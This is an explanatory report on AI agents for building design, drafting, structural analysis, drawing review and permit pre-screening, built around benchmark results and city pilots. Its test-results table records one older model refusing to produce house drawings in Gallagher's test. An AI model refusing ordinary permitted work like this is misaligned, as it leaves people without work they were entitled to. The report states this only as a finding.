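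Peng then connected Claude to Revit through MCP and pyRevit, an open-source program that runs scripts inside Revit. This gave Claude the same access as any other script. Claude followed plain instructions to make walls, windows, ceilings, new floor types and floor plans. When Peng asked for a ceiling in every room on a level, Claude made them correctly and faster than Peng could have by hand.

Claude did badly with stairs because the width, direction, step height and depth, landing and label positions all depend on one another, and it could not get them all right together. Peng had more success after splitting the job into smaller tasks, with reusable instructions for each.

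Peng also gave Claude plans, elevations and sections of the Farnsworth House, Mies van der Rohe's glass house in Illinois, and asked for a model. The result was recognisable but needed too many corrections to be usable. The model was more accurate when Claude followed a fixed order, starting with grid lines and floor levels as an architect would. Peng has not yet compared the time or cost of any of these tasks with manual work, so the claim that ceilings are faster is based on one designer's impression.

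*BIBIMBAP* (2026), a wider set of tests, found a similar pattern. It measures how well language models create, read, update and delete parts of BIM models in IFC, an open file format that many design programs share. The language models could often carry out simple actions when the request gave every parameter. They often failed when a task required geometric reasoning, multi-step calculation, or keeping the relationships between parts intact.

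Those relationships are easy to damage. Suppose the client wants to merge bedrooms 2 and 3 of the example house. Deleting the wall between them takes one command, but the file still lists two rooms, each with its own area and its own row in the room schedule. The 3D view looks right because the mistake is only in the room data, which that view doesn't show.

#### How errors show

The software catches only some mistakes in the agent's code. It returns an error if the agent tries to put a door in a wall that doesn't exist. But it gives no warning if the agent sets a window sill 90 millimetres above the floor when it meant 900, because the command is valid.

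Code can also find many of these silent errors, because a program can read the measurements of every part of the model. The agent can look up the kitchen's area and compare it with the target of 14 square metres, or list all the sills below 800 millimetres. This is the main advantage of a BIM model over a drawing, but the checks cover only the requirements that someone has thought to include.

#### Snaptrude's agent

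Snaptrude, which sells browser-based design software, advertises its October 2026 agent in *Your AI Agent for building design* as a path "from prompt to construction drawings". The user describes the project and attaches a site. The agent generates several building forms, develops a model and corrects errors on request. The user can then produce drawings or export the model to Revit.

The company claims that the model reaches level of development (LOD) 400, which conventionally means that the parts are detailed enough to manufacture and install. For the example house, that would include how the frame of the garden door fits into the wall.

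That is a large step from what the company was known for. AEC Magazine earlier described its AI work as deliberately focused on the conceptual and schematic phases. In May 2026, Snaptrude (2026) wrote that architects now reach a first version more easily but still spend most of their day turning it into something they can take to a client. Because the October claims come from the seller, a buyer should ask for a complete set from a real project and a count of the corrections people made to it.

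### Setting up structural analysis from text

Engineers also have to size structural parts such as the beam over the garden door. They use a separate model made of points, called nodes, and the beams and columns that connect them. They add loads such as the weight of the roof, and software calculates how far each part bends and how much force it carries. Entering all this data takes a lot of repetitive work, and several groups have built agents to do it.

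*A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a text description of a flat frame into a script for OpenSeesPy, a structural analysis package. One agent extracts the dimensions, and another plans the order in which to assemble the frame. Two more agents then work at the same time, one listing the nodes and the other the beams and columns. An ordinary program checks their lists for duplicates, unconnected nodes and beams that end in empty space. If it finds any, the two agents try again, up to five times. Further agents add the loads and write the script.

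The researchers tested the newer design on 20 frames, ten times each. Of the 200 runs, 198 were correct, and the two errors were on different frames. In an earlier design, the agents worked one after another, and accuracy on some of the larger frames was only 60 per cent. The newer design also gives the harder reasoning to a different language model, so the new division of work and the checks may account for only part of the improvement.

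*Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems* (Geng, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-dimensional building with grid lines on the ground plan and a number of storeys for each cell of the grid. A one-storey rectangular building has a 1 in every cell, while an L-shaped one has a 0 in the cells of the missing corner. The paper's agents turn these numbers into one floor plan per storey, connect the floors with columns and write a script for SAP2000, a commercial structural analysis program.

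The researchers tested the system ten times on each of ten irregular frames. A run counted as correct only if all the monitored results were within 1 per cent of those from a model they had built by hand. On average, 90 per cent of runs were correct. A run took less than three minutes and cost less than 20 cents.

These systems need a complete description, including every span, load, material property and beam cross-section. The client's sentence about eight rooms contains none of this. The agents save the engineer the work of entering the frame, but the engineer has to design it first. A failure rate of one in ten is also too high for unchecked use, because a wrong model produces results that look just as finished as a correct one.

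Comparing results between programs would catch some of the failures. *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that turns one text description into scripts for three structural analysis programs, OpenSees, SAP2000 and ETABS. If the three results differed, an engineer would know that at least one script was wrong. But all three scripts come from the same intermediate file, so a wrong span in that file would produce the same error in all three results.

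#### Letting a calculation accept the design

An agent can also help choose the sizes. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Building*, built a system in which only a structural calculation can accept a design. For each limit in the building code, the calculation returns a margin. Where the code sets a maximum, the formula is:

margin = (limit − calculated value) / limit

Suppose the beam over the garden door is allowed to sag by at most 5 millimetres, and the calculation gives 6. The margin is (5 − 6) / 5, or −0.2, so the beam fails. A design passes only if none of its margins is negative.

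An ordinary search program looks for the smallest column that passes, from 45 sizes between 30 centimetres and 2.5 metres. If even the largest fails, the language model proposes a different kind of change, such as adding another structural wall, and the search starts again. The model can suggest any change on a fixed list, but it does not decide whether the result is safe.

The researchers also had a language model decide which designs to accept, keeping everything else the same. Of the designs it accepted, 58 per cent broke the code limits. This is strong evidence against letting an agent approve its own structure by reading the drawings.

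The calculation in the loop wasn't sufficient either, because an agent can satisfy every check in its loop and still fail one that was left out. In tests with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the language model, 91 per cent of designs passed the calculation, but only 36 per cent also passed separate earthquake and wind simulations and the rules on the proportions of beams. The benchmark includes towers, so these rates don't carry over to a one-storey house.

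### Operating the software's screen

Some programs have no suitable API, or their API covers only part of what the menus offer. An agent that reads screenshots and controls the mouse can still use them. *BIMgent* (Deng, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents such an agent for BIM software, and its design shows how much work it takes to turn a floor plan into correct mouse clicks.

The agent starts with a written description or a sketch. An image generator draws a floor plan, a second network finds the walls and openings in it, and a language model corrects the labels, for instance where the network has mistaken a window for a door. The agent then converts positions in the picture to positions on the screen:

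screen x = picture x × (width of the drawing area / width of the picture)

The same formula, with heights instead of widths, gives the vertical position. Suppose the picture is 1,000 pixels wide and the drawing area is 1,500. A wall 400 pixels from the left of the picture belongs 600 pixels from the left of the drawing area. If the 12-metre house fills the width of the drawing area, each pixel there represents 8 millimetres, and a click five pixels off misplaces the wall by 4 centimetres.

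Next, a planning agent lists the main steps in the order architects usually follow, such as creating the layers and then the walls. A second planner looks up each step in the software's manual and breaks it into smaller ones. It can write the exact keystrokes and clicks in advance for keyboard shortcuts and for placing walls. Changing settings is harder, because the agent has to find the right box on the screen. It compares screenshots from before and after the settings window opened, and reads only the part that changed.

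A supervising model checks the screen throughout. BIM software usually displays the type and properties of a new object, so the supervisor can confirm that the agent made an exterior wall, not an interior one. If the result is wrong, the system undoes the step and tries again.

Deng and colleagues tested BIMgent on 25 building tasks. It finished eight (32 per cent). The designs averaged 3 out of 5 on six criteria. The table compares its use of the software with that of the strongest general screen-operating agent tested.

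| Measure | BIMgent | Strongest baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Whole task finished | 32% | 0% |
| Walls created correctly | 86.58% | 31.70% |
| Doors, windows and other openings created correctly | 95.12% | 35.36% |

Two-thirds of the buildings failed despite high success rates for walls and openings, because mistakes compound over a long job. If a building requires three rounds of walls and three of openings, and failures are independent, the chance of getting through all six is (0.8658 × 0.9512)³, or about 56 per cent, before any work on the roof.

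BIMgent used GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, all 2025 models, so its 32 per cent result probably understates what a current agent could do on a screen.

The agent produces an ordinary BIM model, which an architect can edit. Its record of how it built the model is a list of clicks that depend on the window size and the position of each menu, so an architect can't change one number and rerun it, as they could with a script.

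Errors can also stay hidden, because a screenshot shows only one view, and a wall on the wrong layer may look normal in it. To check the whole model, the agent has to open many views and property panels, or export the file and inspect it with code. When a program offers both an API and a graphical interface, the API is better for building the model, and the graphical interface is useful for the few settings the API doesn't cover.

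### Drawing the sheets without design software

An agent can skip the building model and generate the drawings directly, for example by writing a file that gives the position of every line, arc and piece of text on the sheet. Software then doesn't derive the elevation from the plan, so the agent must work out how a wall in one drawing appears in another.

#### Gallagher's test

Gallagher tested this route in October 2026 with thirteen models, from Claude Opus 3 of 2024 to the releases of September 2026. Each received the same prompt and the same folder, which contained Gallagher's rough concept sketches for a simple house and a full construction set that Gallagher had drafted in AutoCAD several years earlier for a different house. The models had to produce a full construction set for the sketched house, which Gallagher says an experienced drafter could have done from the sketches.

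| Models | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 (2024) | Refused to produce drawings |
| Most models of 2025 and early 2026 | Simple, cartoonish drawings |
| All models released before September 2026 | Significant errors in the basic layout of the floor plans |
| Grok 4.7 (September 2026) | Weak drawings overall, with especially poor elevations |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) | The best first draft; after corrections, a set that Gallagher considered good enough for a building permit |

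Only Opus 5.5 drew the overall shape of the roof correctly. The roof had two different slopes. A roof like this is a good test of spatial understanding because the same slopes look different from each side of the house, and all the views have to agree.

Opus 5.5 still made mistakes in its first draft, including at the edges of the roof. Gallagher sent it written comments and two rounds of redlines (corrections marked on a draft drawing), and the model fixed the roof edges in response. Gallagher found the process surprisingly routine and compared many of the mistakes to those of a talented but inexperienced employee.

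The other models got less help. Gallagher gave some of them limited feedback and gave the worst ones none, because their drawings were too poor to be worth correcting. Gallagher acknowledges that a test without any feedback would have been more rigorous, but it would also have been less like practice, where senior architects routinely mark up junior staff's drafts.

#### How much the result proves

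Opus 5.5's first draft was already the best, and its roof shape was right before Gallagher corrected anything, so the uneven feedback does not explain why it came first. The feedback did affect the quality of the final set, though, and another September model might also have improved a great deal after two rounds of redlines.

The quality of the final set is harder to judge, because Gallagher both guided the model and assessed the result. Any error Gallagher missed while redlining would probably escape the final assessment too. A second architect who had not seen the drafts could have caught some of these errors.

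"Permit quality" is also Gallagher's opinion, not a building department's decision. A reviewer in Santa Clara would check the set against the city's list of requirements. A contractor might find different problems, such as a dimension missing from a detail.

Gallagher's folder contained much more than a client could provide. The sketches settled the room arrangement and roof shape, and the reference set showed which sheets to include and how to lay them out. For the example house, the agent would have to develop the room layout itself, choose the roof and find out what the local authority expects. A mistake in any of these steps would carry through to the final sheets, even if they were neatly drawn.

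Despite these limits, the result is important because agents took only a few months to go from floor plans with basic layout errors to a set worth redlining. For a simple house that an architect has already sketched, a late-2026 agent should be able to produce a useful first draft of the whole set. There is much less evidence that it could do the same for a complicated building.

#### Other evidence of spatial skill

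Newer models have appeared since the test and are improving quickly at a related task. Stevenson (2026), in *BenchCAD’s Latest Score Suggests a Very Fast AI-CAD Future*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 0.835 with tools on BenchCAD, compared with 0.444 for Fable 5.1. The benchmark's 100 core cases include rebuilding machine parts from engineering drawings and wiring circuit boards. Like building modeling, they require using code to turn flat drawings into consistent geometry, but machine parts, unlike buildings, don't have to meet planning rules or contain rooms that people walk through.

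The best agent at drafting is not necessarily the best at reading an existing space. Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* gives agents about 20 photographs of each of 50 apartments and asks for floor plans. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 0.586, the same as the human result, on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 1 (perfect answers). Opus 5.5, the best drafter in Gallagher's test, scored below it and another Gemini model. An architect who wants to survey an old house from photographs and then draw its extension might therefore get better results by using a different model for each task.

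### Choosing a route for the example house

The practical difference between the routes becomes clear when the client asks for a small change after the agent has finished the drawings, such as the wider bedroom window from the earlier example.

| Route | What the agent changes | What updates automatically | A likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that calls BIM software | One width in the script or the model | The views and schedules that the software derives from the model | A note that someone typed by hand still has the old width |
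| BIM software on screen | The width in the window's settings | The same views and schedules | The agent selects the window next to it |
| Drawings without design software | The window on each sheet where it appears | Nothing, unless one script generates all the sheets | One elevation still shows the old window |

For a one-off house of this size, direct drawing currently has the best evidence supporting it, provided an architect reviews the drafts. The builder needs a correct set of sheets, and there are few enough for one person to compare line by line. Code that controls BIM software is better if the client is likely to keep changing the design or if engineers need to work on the same model. It also suits larger buildings, where nobody can reliably check every sheet against every other by eye.

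An agent that draws directly can get some of the same benefits if it writes one script for the whole set and stores each dimension only once. Every sheet would then use the same number for the window's width. The script would in effect be a small building model, but the structural engineer couldn't open it in Revit.

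## Checking drawings for errors and conflicts

Suppose the client asks for the wider bedroom window, and the agent redraws the sheets one at a time but leaves the old width on one elevation. Somebody has to catch the error before the builder relies on that sheet. In Gallagher's test, a human architect did this checking with redlines. Agents can do part of it, on their own drawings or other people's. Several American cities also offer automatic checks of house plans before staff review them.

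### What a checker compares

A checker looks for two pieces of information that disagree, which may be on the same sheet. For example, if a note on the section drawing gives the step down to the terrace as 150 millimetres, the checker must check that the note's arrow points to a step.

The two conflicting items may also be on different sheets, as when a mark on the floor plan refers the builder to detail 4 on a sheet that has only three details. Or they may be in different documents. Larger projects usually have a specification, a written document that sets out the materials and the standard of work, and it might list triple glazing where the window schedule lists double. A drawing can also break a rule, such as a minimum ceiling height.

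A program can do some of these checks without AI. Given a list of every sheet and detail, it can quickly test whether each reference points to a detail that exists. But if a mark on a window points to a detail of a door sill, the program will pass it because the detail exists, and the builder will be given the wrong sill. Catching that error requires a checker that understands both drawings.

#### One rule and one window

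Building rules vary in the same way. The International Residential Code, a model code that many American states and cities adapt, requires every bedroom to have an opening a person can climb through in a fire. On the ground floor, the clear opening must be at least 0.465 square metres in area, 508 millimetres wide and 610 millimetres high, with its bottom edge no more than 1,118 millimetres above the floor.

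Suppose bedroom 3 of the example house has a sliding window 1,000 millimetres wide and 1,000 high, with its sill at 900. Only half of it slides open, and the frame takes up some of the rest, which leaves a clear opening of 450 by 900 millimetres:

0.45 × 0.90 = 0.405 m²

The window's clear width and opening area are both too small. If the client widens it by 200 millimetres, the clear width becomes 550 millimetres and the opening area becomes 0.495 square metres, so it passes.

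The arithmetic is easy, but finding the right numbers is harder. A checker that multiplied the overall sizes in the window schedule would get a full square metre and wrongly pass the original window. If it took the width from the elevation that wasn't updated, it would wrongly fail the new one. The code check therefore depends on the sheets being consistent.

Checking bedroom windows also depends on which rooms count as bedrooms. If the plan labels a small room with a wardrobe "study", a program that relies on labels won't check its window. A human reviewer might ask whether someone will sleep there.

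Singapore avoids much of the problem of reading drawings by checking building models instead. According to CORENET X's *Model Checker*, the country's building-approval software first tests whether the file is valid. It then looks for missing data and for models from different disciplines that don't line up. After that, it tests selected regulations, such as headroom, but only where the model contains the necessary information.

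### Agents and planted errors

AEC-Bench, the test in which extra drawing tools had uneven effects, measures how well general-purpose agents do this kind of checking. Mankodiya and colleagues took drawings and specifications from public-sector projects, and experts planted errors by editing the text in place, so that the page otherwise looked the same. The errors included wrong labels, references to sheets that don't exist and swapped values in the specifications. The agent received an instruction and a folder of documents and had to write its findings to a file, which a program compared with the known answers.

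The benchmark has 196 tasks in nine families. The table gives the average score, out of 100, calculated from the individual results of the four models tested (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6).

| What the agent has to do | Tasks | Standard harness | With drawing tools | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a technical question about a detail | 14 | 46 | 79 | +32.2 |
| Find conflicts between specification and drawings | 16 | 39 | 59 | +20.8 |
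| Find the right file, sheet and detail | 12 | 75 | 94 | +18.8 |
| Check a contractor's proposed product against the documents | 36 | 13 | 19 | +6.9 |
| Check that a note describes what its arrow points at | 14 | 25 | 29 | +3.6 |
| Compare the sheet index with the sheets' titles | 14 | 81 | 82 | +1.2 |
| Find every reference to a given detail | 24 | 71 | 71 | −0.5 |
| Check that a detail's title matches the drawing | 15 | 63 | 62 | −1.7 |
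| Find references that lead nowhere | 51 | 75 | 72 | −3.0 |

The tools helped most when the hard part was finding the right place in a large set of drawings. Once the agent had found the right detail, it could usually answer the question. Elsewhere the tools made little difference, and the changes are too small to interpret. For notes and arrows, Mankodiya and colleagues report a fall of 3.6 points, but the scores they list show an average rise of that size. Either way, the change amounts to two runs out of 56, and each agent tried each task only once.

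The arrow tasks show most clearly that these agents couldn't interpret drawings. In two of the 14, the error was clear from the text alone, and every model found it. In ten, the agent had to follow the arrow across the drawing, and the average score was 5 per cent, even though the agents often converted the pages to images and so had the evidence. In 77 per cent of all runs they also extracted the plain text, which loses the position of every note.

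The agents did worst at checking a contractor's proposed product, but for a different reason. They reported too many problems, many of them false, and no model scored above 23. A reviewer who has to dismiss most of the reported problems may stop reading them.

Nomic, which employs most of the team behind AEC-Bench, sells the extra drawing tools. It tells building firms in *What Does AEC-Bench Mean for AEC Firms?* that specialised AI "dramatically outperforms" general-purpose tools, but this is true for only three of the nine families.

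Other tests of drawing skills cover the models that have since replaced these four.

### Reading symbols and whole sets

A checker has to read a drawing correctly to find faults in it. At the start of 2026, models read the words on drawings far better than the symbols. *AECV-Bench* (Kondratenko, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on counting the doors, windows, bedrooms and toilets on 120 floor plans, and on answering 192 questions about other drawings. The best accuracy on questions about text was 95 per cent. The share of plans on which a model counted the doors or windows exactly right was often only 40 to 55 per cent.

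Counting doors and windows matters because their schedules need a row for each item, and a missing row can mean a missing window on site. The count also depends on how each item is classified. Under the benchmark's rules, a double door counts as two doors, but a glazed French door counts as a window. The example house's garden door could count as either a door or a window, depending on how much of it is glass. The models received these rules with each plan, so differences in convention don't fully explain their errors.

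*BlueprintAgent* (2026), which describes a system that turns scanned structural drawings into 3D models, breaks such mistakes down further. Two structural engineers classified the errors that remained across 300 sheets, and a third settled their disagreements. Poor legibility, such as small, rotated or faded text, caused 45 per cent of the errors. Another 25 per cent concerned how beams connect, and 20 per cent involved labels that the system could attach to a neighbouring beam by mistake. The last 10 per cent came from notes on sheets that the system wasn't processing. An agent that checks its own new drawings doesn't have to read faded scans, so the legibility errors should mostly disappear, but the others could remain.

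#### The newest scores

The models of autumn 2026 read drawings much better. *CivilCADBench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on construction drawings for bridges, tunnels and similar structures. Each question has six statements, one to four of them correct, and a model must select all the correct statements and no others. A random guess has a 1 in 56 chance of being right. The wrong statements are based on plausible misreadings, such as assigning a dimension to the neighbouring part.

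| Model | One sheet | A few sheets | A whole set of about 30 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 95.3% | 94.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91.5% | 92.2% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.2% | 75.5% | 69.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the best open model | 60.4% | 63.8% | 58.7% |

The agents in AEC-Bench were held back by difficulty finding the right page in a long set, but GPT-6 Astra had little difficulty with this. On the 330 questions that appeared in both forms, it scored 96.1 per cent when given the relevant pages and 94.5 per cent when it had to find them. A firm that needs an open model because it wants to keep its drawings on its own computers would get much weaker results.

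Answering a question about a drawing is still easier than finding an error, because the question indicates where to look. A checker has to find a wrong window on the third elevation without that help. The scores therefore show that a model can read drawings well enough to check them, but not how many mistakes it would find in an unfamiliar set.

The same models did much worse when a change to one value affected others. In 19 tasks, Zheng and colleagues gave the models an existing drawing and a new dimension, such as a greater slab width, and asked them to revise the drawing. GPT-6 Astra removed 82 per cent of the outdated values but wrote only 48 per cent of the new ones correctly. In one task it calculated the length of a steel bar as 7,902 millimetres instead of 8,712 and failed to update another bar, which made every total in the schedule wrong.

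For the example house, this suggests that an agent would realise that a wider window needs a longer beam above it, but might write down the wrong length. A second pass that only looks for old values would miss this error, so the checker has to recalculate each new value from the drawing, preferably with a program.

Some faults don't appear on the printed sheet, so a checker needs the drawing file to find them. Drafting software sorts lines into named layers, such as walls or dimensions, so that a drafter can hide or edit all the lines of one kind together. When GPT-6 Astra rebuilt printed pages as editable files, only 62 per cent of the points it drew in the right place were on the right layer. Points on the wrong layer still print correctly, so they wouldn't matter to a permit reviewer, but they would make the file harder to edit.

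#### Comparing a plan with a real building

Drawings for an extension or renovation also have to match the existing building. Gemini 4 Carbon matched the human score of about 0.59 on Blueprint-Bench 2, a floor-plan test that measures a related skill. *Blueprint-Bench* (Petersson, Backlund and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test's first version, which also covered image generators and language models without tools.

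Gemini 4 Carbon matched the human score, but the benchmark only measures whether an agent has understood how the rooms connect. An architect would still need a surveyor to measure the walls. The score is based on comparing each plan with the real one as a graph of connected rooms, and it also depends on the number of rooms and doors and on orientation. Rotating or mirroring the whole plan doesn't change the score, so a mirror image of the apartment could get full marks even though it couldn't be used to build an extension. The human score also comes from only some of the 50 apartments, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

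### What permit-checking tools catch

Cities have begun to use automatic checks on real permit applications. The most detailed evidence comes from the City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report*. CivCheck is a program that applicants run before they submit their plans. AI extracts structured data from the documents, and ordinary code then checks the data against fixed rules. Seattle tested it on real applications between March and October 2025, outside its normal permit process.

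One part of the trial covered completeness, such as whether a site plan has a north arrow and a scale. City staff had recorded 90 reasons for rejecting 29 applications. The trial's 34 checks covered 55 of those reasons, and CivCheck found 48 and missed seven. The city's accuracy figure of 87 per cent is based only on those 55. CivCheck found 53 per cent of all 90 reasons.

CivCheck also marked a land survey as required in four cases where staff had decided that the project didn't need one. One of these sites had steep slopes, which normally require a survey, so the tool had applied the rule correctly. But the work was entirely inside an existing basement, so staff consulted the city's geotechnical team and waived the requirement.

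The other part of the trial checked designs against zoning and building rules, including those on the size of bedroom escape windows. In 1,262 checks on 57 applications, CivCheck agreed with the reviewer 91.7 per cent of the time. In 6.4 per cent of checks, it passed something that the reviewer wanted corrected. (Seattle labels these "false positives", because it counts a pass as positive.) In the other 1.9 per cent, it raised an unnecessary objection.

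The 92 per cent agreement rate may overstate how well the tool finds faults, because most checks on a reasonable design pass. The tool missed corrections in 6.4 per cent of checks, or about 81. Seattle doesn't give the total number of faults, so the share the tool caught is unknown. If a fifth of all the checks had involved a real fault, it would have caught about 68 per cent of the faults; if only a tenth had, about 36 per cent.

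The time savings are also estimates. Seattle calculated that the median time to pass the completeness check would fall from 54.5 days to 29 if applicants had fixed everything CivCheck found. Missoula Current's *Some cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting* says the pilot cut this time by about half, but no applicant in the trial used the tool before submitting. Seattle recommended a live pilot of only the completeness checks, because its building codes contain thousands of requirements and some are hard to turn into unambiguous logic.

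From 1 September 2026, Honolulu requires applicants to use CivCheck for most new houses, additions and alterations, according to the Department of Planning and Permitting's *DPP to require CivCheck for eligible residential projects beginning Sept. 1* (2026). City staff still do the official review. In *Getting Started With CivCheck*, the department reports that the average number of corrections per permit fell from 23.5 to 7.7 after it introduced the tool. Decisions took an average of 32.5 days for applications that used it and 73 days for the others.

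The comparison of times probably overstates the tool's benefit, because applicants who chose to use it may have been better prepared, and the department also fast-tracks their applications. Neither figure measures how many faults CivCheck missed. But the 23.5 corrections show that permit drawings had many faults before agents started drawing them.

Other tools cover less. Los Angeles County is trying Archistar, a similar program, on plans for houses replacing those lost to fire. According to LA County's *Rebuilding Together Using AI-Assisted Plan Check* (2026), the program can check room sizes, ceiling heights, stairs, glazing and smoke alarms. It can't yet check structural plans and calculations, energy documents, or plumbing, wiring and ventilation plans. One of its tests checks that the new house's footprint is no more than 10 per cent larger than the old one's. The example house, at 120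 square metres, would pass if the old house had covered at least 109.1 square metres.

Austin uses Archistar only for zoning. The City of Austin's *Residential Plan Review Pre-Check Tool* describes a rules engine with no language model. The city calls the tool "highly accurate" without giving a figure. City staff still have to judge site-specific conditions and design standards that depend on context.

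### The errors that remain

Each round of permit corrections in Seattle adds a month or more. The City of Seattle's *Can AI speed construction permitting in Seattle?* (2026) explains that applicants save the most time when a check removes a whole round, which requires finding every fault. If the check misses even one, the applicant may still have to wait another month.

If a construction set contains 200 cross-references and each has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, then on average two are wrong. The chance of at least one error is 87 per cent, as in the 200-step agent run described earlier.

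If a checker catches 70 per cent of the errors, each reference has a 0.3 per cent chance of staying wrong, and the chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.997²⁰⁰ = 45%

| Share of errors caught | Average number left | Chance that at least one remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 87% |
| 70% | 0.6 | 45% |
| 91% (two separate checks, each catching 70%) | 0.18 | 16% |
| 99% | 0.02 | 2% |

These invented rates assume that errors are independent and that a checker's chance of catching one doesn't depend on the others. In practice, errors often come in groups. If an agent renumbers a sheet and forgets to update the references to it, a dozen references break at once. If errors were grouped like this but their average number stayed the same, more drawing sets would have none and the bad sets would have many, which would also make the problem easier to spot.

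The figure for two checks is the most doubtful, because it is right only if the second checker is equally likely to catch an error whether or not the first one missed it. A model that fails to follow an arrow once will probably fail again, so running the same agent twice may leave the chance of catching an error close to 45 per cent. A program, a different model or a human reviewer is more likely to catch what the first check missed.

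False alarms also limit how many checks are worth adding, because someone has to review every flag. If the checker wrongly flags 2 per cent of the correct references, it raises about three false alarms for every real error it finds.

Generating cross-references from a single list is better than having an AI check them. An agent that draws the example house with a script can take every sheet and detail number from that list, so every reference points to something that exists. The architect can then use the review to check that each mark points to the right detail and that the detail will keep the rain out.

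## Testing whether a client would accept the work

Drawings can be consistent with one another and meet the building code but still not be what the client wanted. If the living room of the example house had no wall long enough for a sofa, a checker would find nothing wrong, but the client could reasonably send the design back. Judging a finished commission requires comparing it with the brief and with what a competent professional would have delivered. The Remote Labor Index makes this comparison for a wide range of freelance work.

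### How the index judges a commission

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly as freelance jobs on Upwork. The projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours, but a few took more than 100, which raises the mean to 28.9.

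Each project consists of a brief, a folder of input files and the work a professional delivered. The agent gets the brief and the files. Three people then separately compare the agent's work with the professional's and score it.

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | A reasonable client would not accept the work |
| 2 | The work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it |
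| 3 | The same as 2, and the work is better overall than the professional's |

The majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that score 2 or 3.

The researchers first tried a detailed checklist for each project, but an agent could satisfy it and still deliver amateurish work, especially in design. A checklist for the example house might require eight rooms, a door to the garden and a dimension on every wall, and the layout in which five inside doors open into the living room would pass.

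The judges agreed with each other 94.4 per cent of the time. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because almost all the work was bad. If two judges each passed a random 2.5 per cent of the projects, they would still agree on most of them:

0.975² + 0.025² = 95%

High agreement is therefore weak evidence that the judges could recognise the rare good piece of work. The researchers rechecked everything the judges had passed, which helps. When judges had to decide which of two AI deliverables was better, or whether they were equal, they agreed only 56.9 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. The judges also knew which work was the AI's, which could have made them stricter or more lenient.

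An evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average, which is enough time to see whether a set of drawings looks complete and follows the brief. But a judge who spent all that time checking 200 cross-references would have about three seconds for each. A reasonable client might well accept a house whose bedroom window is 6 centimetres too narrow to escape through, so work that passes the index still needs a permit reviewer's checks.

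In another respect the standard is high. The freelancers had worked an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork, and they chose which of their past projects to offer. A second freelancer given the same brief would probably not match the first every time, so even a good professional might score below 100 per cent.

### From percentages to projects

The rates are easier to understand as numbers of projects. The mid-2026 results in the table come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and Anthropic published the November results.

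| Results published | Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus, the best at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
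| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Opus 5.5 is ahead of GPT-6 Astra by one project, and a gap that small means little. If the 240 projects were a random sample of similar freelance work, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points either way for Fable 5.2's rate and about 5 for Fable 5's. The difference between those two rates is far too large to be due to chance.

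Some reports also give Fable 5's rate as 16.1 per cent. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the judges had evaluated only 218 of its projects when the US government restricted access to the model, so that rate corresponds to 35 passes. The later figure of 38 out of 240 implies that three of the remaining 22 projects passed.

Some of the rise since 2025 comes from better test conditions. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first agents tested had one hour per project and little of the relevant software installed. By mid-2026, each had up to 24 hours, a graphics processor when the job needed one, and a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, including Blender and FreeCAD for 3D work.

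However, the newer models probably account for most of the rise. Claude Opus 4.5 completed only about 4 per cent of the projects, even though the researchers had already extended the time limit and installed more software when they tested it.

#### No separate rate for architecture

The published rates combine all 23 fields. Neither the Center for AI Safety nor Anthropic gives a separate rate for architecture or computer-aided design (CAD), and the overall rate is a poor guide to either. If 15 of the 240 projects were architectural, for example, Fable 5.2's 99 passes could include all of them or none. Even a separate rate would be rough, because one more or one fewer pass among 15 projects would change it by about 7 percentage points.

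The failures of 2025 suggest that architecture was harder than average for agents. Mazeika and colleagues found that the successes were mostly in audio, image generation, writing and data visualisation. They name architecture, along with game and web development, as work in which agents often could not check the result and fix their mistakes. Gallagher's test of Opus 5.5 shows that agents have since improved at this, but it covered only one simple house.

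Success on the index also isn't lower for jobs that took the professional longer, so a short drawing job isn't necessarily safe to hand to an agent.

### A floor plan and a bathroom

The Center for AI Safety shows what three models delivered for one architectural project. The client supplied 12 files, including a scanned cadastral plan (from the official property register), measurements and photographs of the site. The client asked for a clean floor plan with dimensions, several ways to furnish the rooms, and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom.

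The agent gets much better information here than the eight-room description provides, but it has to reconcile several sources. Suppose one wall is 412 pixels long on the scan and the client measured it as 4.12 metres, so each pixel represents a centimetre. If another wall is 305 pixels long but the client measured 3.20 metres, either the scan is distorted or one of the client's measurements is wrong. A careful drafter would check the photographs for a reason and tell the client about the conflict, rather than trace the scan and print a dimension that could be 15 centimetres out.

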